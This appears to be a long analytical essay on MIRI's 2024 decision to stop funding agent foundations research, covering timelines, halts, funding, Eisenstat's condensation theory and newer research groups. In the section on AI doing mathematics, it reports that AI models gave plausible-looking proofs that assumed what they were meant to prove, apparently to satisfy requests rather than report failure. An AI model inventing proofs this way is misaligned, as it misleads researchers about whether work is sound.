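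Demski had a separate reason to concentrate his forecast on the years before 2030. Much recent progress has come from rapid growth in spending on computing, which cannot continue for much longer. If superintelligence has not arrived by 2030, he expects its chance of arriving in any given year to fall sharply.

By the end he had lowered his estimate to about 30%. He said his median ranged from a few years to several decades, depending on whom he had spoken to most recently. Both men had spent years on the theory of agents and still disagreed by a factor of at least 30, so expertise in this field is evidently not enough to settle the date.

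Benson-Tilsen thinks people who work on existential risk put too much effort into plans that help only if AGI arrives within ten years, and too little into plans that need longer. His view bears on MIRI's decision because agent foundations needs longer. Even on Demski's final estimate, there was a 70% chance that theorists would have more than about five years.

MIRI's leaders could accept this and still drop the programme. The median in their staff poll already implied an even chance that more than nine years remained. Their pessimism therefore makes sense only if they also thought the theory needed much longer than that, or that this kind of work would never produce it.

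### How fast theorists expect to work

Alex Altair, who defends agent foundations research without experiments, wrote in *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023) that he expected even incremental results to take years, and that any precise time estimate would feel like a lie. Using a PhD as a guide, he thought he should have something he could write up as a paper by the end of his third year, and hoped for a substantial body of results, even if they were negative, by the end of his sixth.

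He started in 2022, so his sixth year ends around the start of 2028, a few months after the median forecast date for weakly general AI. Even substantial results from one person would be far from the theory that Soares and Fallenstein wanted.

One commenter asked whether Altair could find a way to get feedback in less than a few years. Another warned that pressure for speed might push researchers towards easier problems, and pointed out that Einstein first noticed something strange about light at 16 and had a publishable theory about ten years later. This is a good argument against judging a theorist after two years, but it also supports MIRI's worry. Einstein was exceptionally able and still took about ten years, which is roughly as long as MIRI's researchers thought they had.

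Demski added that trial and error helps capabilities research more than alignment research. An engineer who fails to make a system more capable can try again, but the first uncaught mistake in aligning a superintelligence could leave no chance to correct it. Capabilities engineers can therefore succeed with methods they only half understand, while theorists who want a guarantee of alignment have to finish their theory.

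Altair agrees with MIRI about priorities, and wrote that an additional person would do more good by slowing down AI than by working on agent foundations. He continues with theory because he thinks he is much better at it than at policy, and because he does not believe anyone else has the problem under control. His position is consistent with MIRI's decision to put its own money and attention into policy, but it also explains why a particular theorist need not follow MIRI's example.

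### Research during a halt

MIRI was campaigning for a halt, which would remove the deadline. In the newsletter that announced the team's departure, MIRI described its case for an "off-switch", the legal and technical means for governments to stop dangerous AI projects if they later decided to. It also pointed readers to an argument by Rob Bensinger, a MIRI staff member, that the United States should lead an international alliance to halt progress towards superintelligence.

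The reader who questioned the team's departure thought it contradictory to want a halt but not the research it would make time for. Another commenter argued that the value of a delay is its length multiplied by the rate at which people gain insights into alignment, so a year's delay in which nobody learned anything would be worth nothing. A commenter on the January 2024 strategy feared a worse outcome, in which MIRI had little influence on governments but discouraged people from technical research.

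MIRI replied that its leaders had too little hope in agent foundations in particular. They thought this kind of research would yield insights too slowly to be worth supporting, but MIRI did not dispute that research during a halt would matter.

This reply needs a reason other than the deadline, because a halt of several decades would postpone the deadline. One such reason is Soares and Yudkowsky's belief that cognitively enhanced people should do the work. If a halt lasts long enough to produce much more able researchers, those researchers might quickly redo whatever today's theorists could achieve, and starting early would add little.

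The reader who saw the contradiction had anticipated this. Even if the plan was to wait for "superbabies", children with genes selected for intelligence, MIRI would presumably want to leave them as much earlier work as possible. Able successors may need less help, but a record of which approaches fail and why would still save them time.

Human enhancement depends on a halt to AI development even more than the theory does, because it would not come in time without one. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of mind uploading arriving before AGI at 0.5%, though only 92 people answered. A commenter on MIRI's strategy thought selecting embryos over several generations could produce much smarter people within a century or two.

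Enhanced people might not be safe either. One commenter argued that even the kindest person, given superhuman intelligence and millions of subjective years, could destroy everyone else by accident. Another suggested uploading many people with different values and enhancing them slowly, so that no one got far ahead of the others. This would limit the danger, but the problem Demski studies would remain. An uploaded person who can edit their own mind has to decide whether to trust the result, and everyone else has to decide whether to trust that person. Demski's theory might therefore be useful to enhanced people, even though enhancement is supposed to make the theory unnecessary.

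### What an early start is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a long halt. Early work matters only to the extent that it makes the theory more likely to be finished during the halt, so

gain from early work = P(long halt) × [P(finished with early work) − P(finished without it)].

This example assumes a 20% chance of a long halt. If theorists finish in 40% of long halts when the work started early and in 38% when it did not, the gain from starting early is 0.4 percentage points (0.20 × 0.02). If they finish in only 20% without early work, the gain is 4 percentage points (0.20 × 0.20). These figures are illustrative and do not come from anyone in the dispute.

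The chance of a halt and the theory's prospects after an early start are the same in both versions, but the gain in one is ten times the gain in the other. Someone can therefore believe the theory has a good chance of success and still see little reason to fund it now. This may be why a MIRI staff member called the existence of the research "net-positive" while defending the decision to stop supporting it.

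Under the same assumptions, policy work can be the better investment when an early start would barely improve theorists' chance of finishing during a halt. Suppose MIRI could use the money to raise the chance of a halt from 20% to 21%. If theorists finish in 38% of halts without an early start, the extra point adds 0.38 percentage points to the chance that a halt happens and they finish, almost as much as early research would. If they finish in only 20%, it adds 0.2 points, compared with 4 for early research. A halt would have other benefits, so this comparison understates the value of policy work.

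How much an early start helps depends heavily on the length of the halt. Suppose theorists get a five-year head start. In a 50-year halt, it lets them finish in time when they otherwise wouldn't only if the theory takes between 50 and 55 years. In a ten-year halt, the range is 10 to 15 years. Someone with no idea how long the theory will take might consider every doubling of the required time equally likely, so that 10 to 20 years is as probable as 20 to 40. On that assumption, the 10-to-15-year range is about four times as probable as the 50-to-55-year range.

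A commenter on MIRI's strategy used similar reasoning to argue for training researchers in mind uploading now. If a pause is short or fragile, people need to be ready when it begins, whereas an indefinite pause would give them time to build the field from nothing. An off-switch makes a short or fragile pause more likely, because governments might use it suddenly after an accident and then come under pressure to lift the halt. MIRI wants a halt that lasts until people understand AI far better. The longer and more secure MIRI expects that halt to be, the weaker the case for starting early.

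The calculation omits the 80% of cases in which no long halt occurs. If early work raised the chance of finishing the theory in time in those cases from zero to 1%, it would add 0.8 percentage points overall, twice the smaller gain above. MIRI's leaders evidently thought this chance was very low, but a small difference between low estimates is enough to change the answer.

The calculation also compares early work with none, but MIRI's decision affected only how much work was done, because Demski and others continued with other funding. The decision still mattered, since the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), which applied for a grant on behalf of several former MIRI researchers, received only relatively small amounts. If the few people who understand the unpublished results on tiling had left the field, researchers in a future halt would have had to start from behind where the field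 stood in 2024.

### Whether AI could do the mathematics

In an open letter drafted in 2024 but never published, a commenter gave a reason to continue the research that does not depend on a halt. There might be a period when AI systems can speed up research but are not yet dangerous. Theorists could then do many years of work quickly if they had questions ready, which they would not have if they had dropped the subject.

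At least the first half of this prediction looks much better now than it did in 2024. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians ran a test called First Proof, which gave AI systems a week to solve ten research-level questions, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that the questions were lemmas, or intermediate steps, from papers the group had written but not yet released, so a system could not simply look up the proofs. Five of the proofs from OpenAI's model appeared to be correct, as did six from Google DeepMind's Aletheia, though experts disagreed about one of Aletheia's.

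According to Terence Tao, AI systems also helped move about 100 of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős into the "solved" column within a few months. Mostly they found solutions that people had already published. In other cases they combined known theorems, often in conversation with a mathematician. Scientific American reported at least two original and valid proofs that needed little human input.

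Working mathematicians describe a smaller benefit than these results might suggest. Pixton (2026) wrote in August that AI was very useful for routine programming. He thought some conversations with it had become a net gain for his understanding of mathematics that year, but that the effect was still relatively small.

Agent foundations researchers have already used such systems for Lorell's proof about natural latents and for Kosoy and Pathak's improved regret bound, so the work described in the open letter has begun on a small scale.

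Both successes started from an exact question that people had already asked. Wentworth and Lorell had published their conjecture, and Kosoy and Pathak had defined the problem and obtained a weaker bound. Kosoy's programme has many such questions because learning theory has standard measures of success, but Demski has fewer. Nobody has yet found the right conditions to state for an agent with limited time to think, so there is no theorem for an AI to prove. Demski has said that AI can do the mathematical equivalent of heavy lifting, but that his subject also needs conceptual work.

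When Demski asked AI models to prove new theorems in 2025, they usually gave proofs that looked plausible but contained a basic error, often assuming what they were meant to prove. Newer models made errors that were harder to spot. He suspected that training had made the models too inclined to satisfy requests, so they argued for a theorem instead of reporting that they could not prove it. In another discussion he called such models worse than useless for this research, but thought they could do much more if they stopped inventing proofs. First Proof suggests that the models have since improved, but about half of the answers there still failed, and experts had to work out which.

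Wentworth expects people's understanding to remain the bottleneck even if AI does part of the research, because someone has to be able to "distinguish slop from actual progress".

Software can do part of the checking, as Lean did for Lorell's proof, but a person must still confirm that the formal statement says what its author meant. No program can make the hardest judgement, which is whether the definitions capture anything real about agents or concepts. A system could produce a thousand correct theorems about a poor definition of trust, and a theorist who did not understand trust could not tell that the definition was poor.

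People make mistakes in proofs without AI too. Lean would have caught the flaw in the proof that Wentworth and Lorell announced in 2025, so combining AI with formal checking can make proofs more reliable as well as faster to produce.

An AI-generated proof may not help anyone understand the result. A researcher who had just seen AI solve one of his open problems argued in *Even more on AI and math* that a proof has two purposes, to establish that a statement is true and to give insight into why. He expected that people would trust many future proofs without understanding them. Lorell's proof is already close to this. That loss of understanding is acceptable for many mathematical purposes, but agent foundations researchers want to know why a system can be trusted, so much of a proof's value to them is in its explanation.

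The mathematician Collas (2026) thought mathematics was better placed than other sciences to check AI companies' claims, because anyone can examine a proof without asking permission. He worried more about whether institutions would keep funding the slow work of building a shared understanding. Agent foundations is a much smaller field with the same difficulty, and only a handful of people know it well enough to judge a new definition.

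Wentworth's argument partly supports the open letter. If people have to understand the subject before they can use AI's answers, they need to start before the useful period begins. But the same requirement also weakens the letter's case by limiting how much time AI can save, because theorists given ten times as many proofs would not learn ten times as fast.

AI systems might eventually do the conceptual work too. In 2025 Benson-Tilsen predicted that within the next few years language models would probably not come up on their own with many concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as those of their human colleagues. First Proof and the Erdős problems do not test this prediction, because people supplied the questions and most of the concepts. If he is wrong, theorists would have a much more powerful assistant, but it would be close to the kind of system they wanted the theory for. They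 would have to judge its definitions of trust without yet having a theory of when to trust it.

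## Whether MIRI's experience counts against the whole approach

MIRI's leaders knew agent foundations as well as anyone, and they lost hope in it. Two participants in an online discussion disagreed about what outsiders should conclude from that. The first pointed out that MIRI had plenty of savings to keep paying for technical research but judged it not worth the money. This participant thought the leaders' experience and track record made their judgement relevant to any discussion of neglected approaches to AI safety.

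The second participant agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares that the work MIRI used to fund would probably yield few useful results, but didn't think this applied to all agent foundations research. They were hopeful about natural abstractions, singular learning theory, computational mechanics (which works out the fewest states a predictor must track) and agents with incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked. As far as the second participant knew, Yudkowsky and Soares had been aware of only natural abstractions. They also advised the first participant to argue for the position directly instead of citing an organisation.

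MIRI's judgement deserves some weight because its leaders had staked their reputations on this research, had seen the unpublished results, and had money to continue. But MIRI was a small group with its own habits, including the neglect of learning theory that Kosoy criticised, and it worked on a particular list of problems.

MIRI's track record doesn't help either side much. If Yudkowsky and Soares are good judges of research directions, they probably chose promising problems, and their disappointment counts against the wider approach. If they are poor judges, their list was a poor sample of what theorists could try, but their later pessimism is also less reliable. They also chose the 2017 research push and gave it up within four years, which is some evidence against their judgment.

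The second participant's list defends fewer theorists than it seems to. Soares shared Wentworth's hope about natural abstractions, so that subject isn't entirely outside MIRI's experience. Researchers can test singular learning theory and computational mechanics on trained networks, so someone could accept the second participant's whole argument and still agree with the critics who distrust theory without experiments. Demski's work on trust directly continues a MIRI problem, and the second participant had conceded that work of that kind was unlikely to yield much.

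A reader of MIRI's June 2024 notice asked for a post-mortem on its agent foundations work. The notice did not list which problems had stalled or why, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the same obstacles would stop a different group.

### How many people worked on it

Judging by the names on its papers, roughly a dozen people did agent foundations research at MIRI between 2013 and 2024, perhaps four to eight at any one time. This estimate is rough because associates came and went and some staff also worked on the 2017 push. It implies 44 to 88 person-years of work, about what a mathematics department of fifty researchers does in one or two years.

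A small group is less likely to succeed even if its approach can work, so its failure is weaker evidence against the approach. As an example with invented numbers, suppose someone is initially 50% confident that the approach can work. If a workable approach would have given a group of MIRI's size an 80% chance of clear success by 2024, the group's failure should lower that confidence to about 17%. If the chance of success was only 20%, confidence should fall to about 44%. Headcount is not the only measure of effort, though. Turing defined computation working alone, and a field that needs one good idea may gain little from more people.

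More people appear to work on such theory now. Demski, Eisenstat, Payor, Wentworth, Lorell, Kosoy and Appel are seven of them. Dovetail, a research group that Alex Altair leads with Alfred Harwood, planned in 2025 to have four to six other members, which would bring the total to 13 to 15, not counting university researchers or part-time students. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a yearly survey of AI safety research, estimates the effort on that subject alone at one to ten full-time researchers.

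The two totals are not equivalent, because most of Dovetail's members are newcomers. Altair has found that newcomers need about three months to learn the subject, longer than the ten weeks of the basic fellowship. But AI now does some of the work. In 2025 Demski thought AI models were worse than useless for this research, but he has since said that with Claude 4.8 he felt he could "just keep going and keep making progress".

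### Where the money comes from

The largest list of grants is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). In that round, twelve evaluators recommended how Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, should distribute $34.33 million. The list below shows the grants to researchers in this field, with MIRI's grant for comparison.

| Recipient | Recommended grant |
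|---|---|
| Sam Eisenstat's research programme | $593,000 |
| John Wentworth | $258,000 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), two grants | $244,000 |
| David Lorell | $230,000 |
| James Payor | $202,000 |
| Kosoy's laboratory, CORAL | $140,000 |
| Total for the theorists | $1,667,000 |
| MIRI, general support | $1,607,000 |

The theorists' total is about 5% of the round. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that AI projects as a whole received 86%. MIRI would get $1,392,000 of its grant only if other donors matched it by the end of 2025, so the theorists' money was more certain.

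Kosoy's laboratory has two researchers and spent about $400,000 in a year. At that rate, the theorists' grants would pay for about eight researchers for a year. The grants exceed the $1.25 million a year that Open Philanthropy gave to all of MIRI from 2017, before adjusting for inflation. The field is therefore at least as well funded as it was at MIRI, but much of its money depends on one donor.

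MIRI also still has ties to this work. The fund planned to pay half of Eisenstat's grant through MIRI, a year after MIRI declined to sponsor the Agent Foundations team as a group. Kosoy lists MIRI among the funders of her recent research. Soares and Bourgon were two of the six evaluators on the fund's main track, which recommended $634,000 of the theorists' total. Neither necessarily supported the grants, because the process favours applications that at least one evaluator is excited about.

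Kosoy's funding request to hire a third researcher raised nothing on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support. Nobody commented on the request, so its failure doesn't show that reviewers considered and rejected it. Her laboratory's other funders include the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that also funds Dovetail's fellowships. In April 2026, the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) advertised Dovetail's latest fellowship round to its own mathematicians and said that applicants needed no experience of AI safety.

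### Condensation

Since the team left MIRI, its former members have published work besides the results on trust. Eisenstat's condensation, published in a 2025 paper, is the most ambitious new theory. Like Wentworth, Eisenstat wants to know when two minds that understand the same data will have the same concepts.

Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), explains the theory with an information desk. Visitors can ask several questions at once from a fixed list. The answers are in notebooks, each labelled with the questions it helps to answer, and the clerk has to fetch every notebook whose label includes something the visitor asked. The only aim is to fetch as little text as possible. If the notebooks on fluid mechanics and on population dynamics both explain differential equations, the clerk fetches the same explanation twice for a visitor who asks about both subjects. Putting the explanation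 in a third notebook with both labels avoids this repetition, and the shared notebook corresponds to a concept.

*Elementary condensation* (2026) gives a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Then three more fair coins each pick a word from that topic, "cat" or "dog" for animals and "hammer" or "saw" for tools. The topic and the three word choices are one bit each, four bits in all. The table shows how many bits the clerk fetches under three ways of filing them.

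| Filing | One word | Two words | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least possible | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Each word in its own notebook | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Everything in one notebook | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Topic in a shared notebook, each choice in its own | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Ordinary compression minimises only total length, so the single notebook, which holds four bits, would be good enough. But someone who wants one word then has to read all four bits. Only the filing that separates the topic from the choices is best for every question.

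To state this generally, let Λ_B be the notebook labelled with the set of questions B. Whenever the clerk fetches Λ_B, the clerk also fetches every notebook whose label includes all of B and more, so Λ_B costs only the information that those wider notebooks lack. The cost of answering a set of questions A is

score(A) = sum, over every B that overlaps A, of H(Λ_B | all notebooks with wider labels than B),

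where H is the average information in bits. The notebooks fetched must be enough to reconstruct the answers, so the score can never be lower than the information in the answers themselves. A condensation is perfect if its score equals that minimum for every A.

Eisenstat proved that perfect condensations of the same data agree. If Alice and Bob each have one, then for any label B, Alice's notebook B and all her wider notebooks together determine the contents of Bob's, and his determine hers. When the scores are only nearly perfect, the match is approximate, and some information in one of Alice's notebooks may be in a neighbouring notebook of Bob's.

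Eisenstat's theorem extends Wentworth and Lorell's result. A natural latent is a single quantity, whereas a condensation can contain many, arranged from general to particular. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) proves that any natural latent gives a condensation with at most twice the error, and that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's theorem.

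Perfection is demanding because any single item must reveal every shared notebook that helps describe it. "Cat" reveals the topic at once, but one toss of a coin reveals little about its bias. Some data has no good condensation. Take two fair coin tosses and a record of whether they matched. Any two of these three items are independent, so they have nothing to put in a shared notebook, and each item needs its own bit. Someone who asks about all three reads three bits, although two would be enough. The same is true of a message, a random key and the encrypted text.

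Demski adds that the theory ignores how much computation is needed, and that its rule for fetching notebooks is hard to justify except by the results it gives. If the clerk could fetch one notebook for each possible request, the best arrangement would be a separate, compressed answer to every request, with no shared concepts. He thinks penalising storage as well as retrieval might bring shared concepts back. A sceptical commenter said that mathematical theories of alignment tend to rest on doubtful assumptions and to leave out something vital, such as the amount of computation required.

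Eisenstat's paper gives no method for finding a good condensation. *Elementary condensation* used Eisenstat's score to compare two ways of extracting concepts from small language models. A sparse autoencoder describes a network's activity with many features, only a few of them active at once. Principal component analysis, an older method, finds the directions in which the activity varies most. On artificial data with seven hidden concepts, the autoencoder came 86% of the way to the ideal score. It did better than principal component analysis on both this data and the openings of children's stories, though only slightly better on the stories.

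The older method did clearly better on a task where the model had to recognise which of 50 words had appeared before. The autoencoder had used its few features for individual words, such as "pen", and captured nothing about the rest. When the experimenter cut the list to eight words, the older method's lead shrank in proportion. The experimenter had expected the autoencoder to win, so they learned something from the score. But they had not tested Eisenstat's main claim, that two good condensations agree. They proposed testing it by comparing two autoencoders that start from different random numbers.

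Condensation is a precise definition with a uniqueness theorem, at about the same stage as natural latents. Outsiders have already extended it and used it to measure something, and the reviewers of 2016 could not say the same of MIRI's papers. This progress does not settle whether MIRI stopped too early. Eisenstat worked at MIRI until shortly before he published, and if he developed part of the theory there, MIRI's leaders may have known of it and still lost hope.

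### What the new groups have produced

Altair, a former MIRI fellow, started Dovetail's fellowship in 2024 with a $60,000 grant. According to his *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (2025), 14 people applied and four took part. In three months they wrote four explanations of existing research, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces, but no papers. He had paid for only about 1,000 hours of work, roughly half a year for one person. He wrote that theory takes longer than three months to yield anything useful, but that his own skill might also be part of the reason for the limited results, since he had not produced a result in three years.

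In *Our research agenda*, Dovetail says it wants to turn the arguments that AI threatens human survival into theorems, and to identify safe designs through mathematics instead of experiments on existing models. It also accepts that the problems it works on have no well-defined criteria for success.

The second cohort's projects were closer to research on current AI. In *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* (2026), Santiago Cifuentes announced an extension of a 2025 theorem by Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Roughly, the original theorem is that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its environment, which an observer can recover from the agent's choices. Cifuentes extended it to agents that act partly at random and to environments the agent sees only in part. These conditions are more realistic, and DeepMind's researchers also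 consider the subject worth studying. Other fellows spoke on computational mechanics and on whether rewards can express every goal. Harwood's most useful contribution so far may be finding, with Jeremy Gillen, a flaw in Wentworth and Lorell's proof.

AFFINE took a different approach at its first seminar, held from late April to late May 2026 in a château in Bohemia, with thirty participants and mentors including Demski, Kosoy and Ngo. *AFFINE a retrospective* (2026) explains that the organisers wanted "ambitious, holistic theory work" and told participants not to aim for results within the month. Participants rated the seminar's effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6 out of 10. The organisers said they could not measure their real aim, which was to free people to think without worrying about output. This approach may be the right way to train theorists, but it leaves funders with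 little to judge by besides the participants' enthusiasm.

The record since June 2024 is good for a field of this size, but experienced researchers produced nearly all the important results. Condensation, Demski's theorems and the regret bounds of Kosoy and Appel all came from people who had worked at MIRI or with its funding. The new groups have mostly taught newcomers, and it is too early to expect much else of them.

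### Whether MIRI's verdict put people off

Kosoy complained that many people took MIRI's loss of hope as a verdict on every approach of this kind. At least one person in the online discussion did so. If many others did too, there should be signs in funding, hiring or attendance.

The available numbers do not show a decline. Dovetail went from four fellows on a small private grant to a government-funded group that has recruited repeatedly. Bagiński and Roberts wrote in *Applications open for the Online wing of the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar* that they added online places because of an influx of applications. Iliad's *Announcing Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* invited applications for its third conference, in Pittsburgh in March 2026. AFFINE has also made plans to grow. Manifund's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* gives AFFINE's budget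 as $180,000 for a seminar and about $1.6 million for a full fellowship, and Manifund's *AFFINE event prep* mentions a second seminar in January.

This evidence has gaps. Iliad planned for about 35 people because it had limited space, so that figure is weak evidence of demand. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants show no trend on their own. No one can count the students who read MIRI's announcement and never applied. Whatever effect the verdict had on other people, MIRI itself stopped employing a team of theorists while it was hiring for communications and policy.

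The best testimony for a wider effect comes from a funder at MATS, who gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety. In *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024), the funder wrote that large funders had moved away from "agent foundations and interpretability" towards applied research. MIRI's verdict can explain at most the move away from agent foundations, because interpretability researchers do experiments on neural networks and MIRI had not given up on their work in June 2024. A general preference for research with quick, practical results explains the move away from both fields.

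PIBBSS also moved towards experiments, and its leaders gave reasons unrelated to MIRI. Nora Ammann, who had led it, wrote that after its first two years she was not entirely happy with its research output. She had seen many promising theories fail to become useful because nothing in the real world guided them. She dated the change in her thinking to the summer of 2023, several months before MIRI announced that research was no longer its top priority. PIBBSS's research director also preferred projects that researchers could test quickly on current AI, but thought MIRI's change of course was a reason for PIBBSS to host some that could not be tested this way.

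The growth of language models is enough to explain much of the movement towards experiments. A student can train a small model, test a hypothesis and write a paper within three months, even if the result is unexpected. Altair gave this as the main reason comparable programmes produce papers when his does not. AFFINE's organisers likewise blamed funders and programmes that reward quick, visible results, and did not mention MIRI's verdict.

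Support began to fall before January 2024, and it fell for other basic research as well as agent foundations. If MIRI's verdict had been the main cause, the fall should have come after January or June 2024 and mainly affected agent foundations. The verdict may still have discouraged particular donors and students, but so far the evidence for that is testimony.
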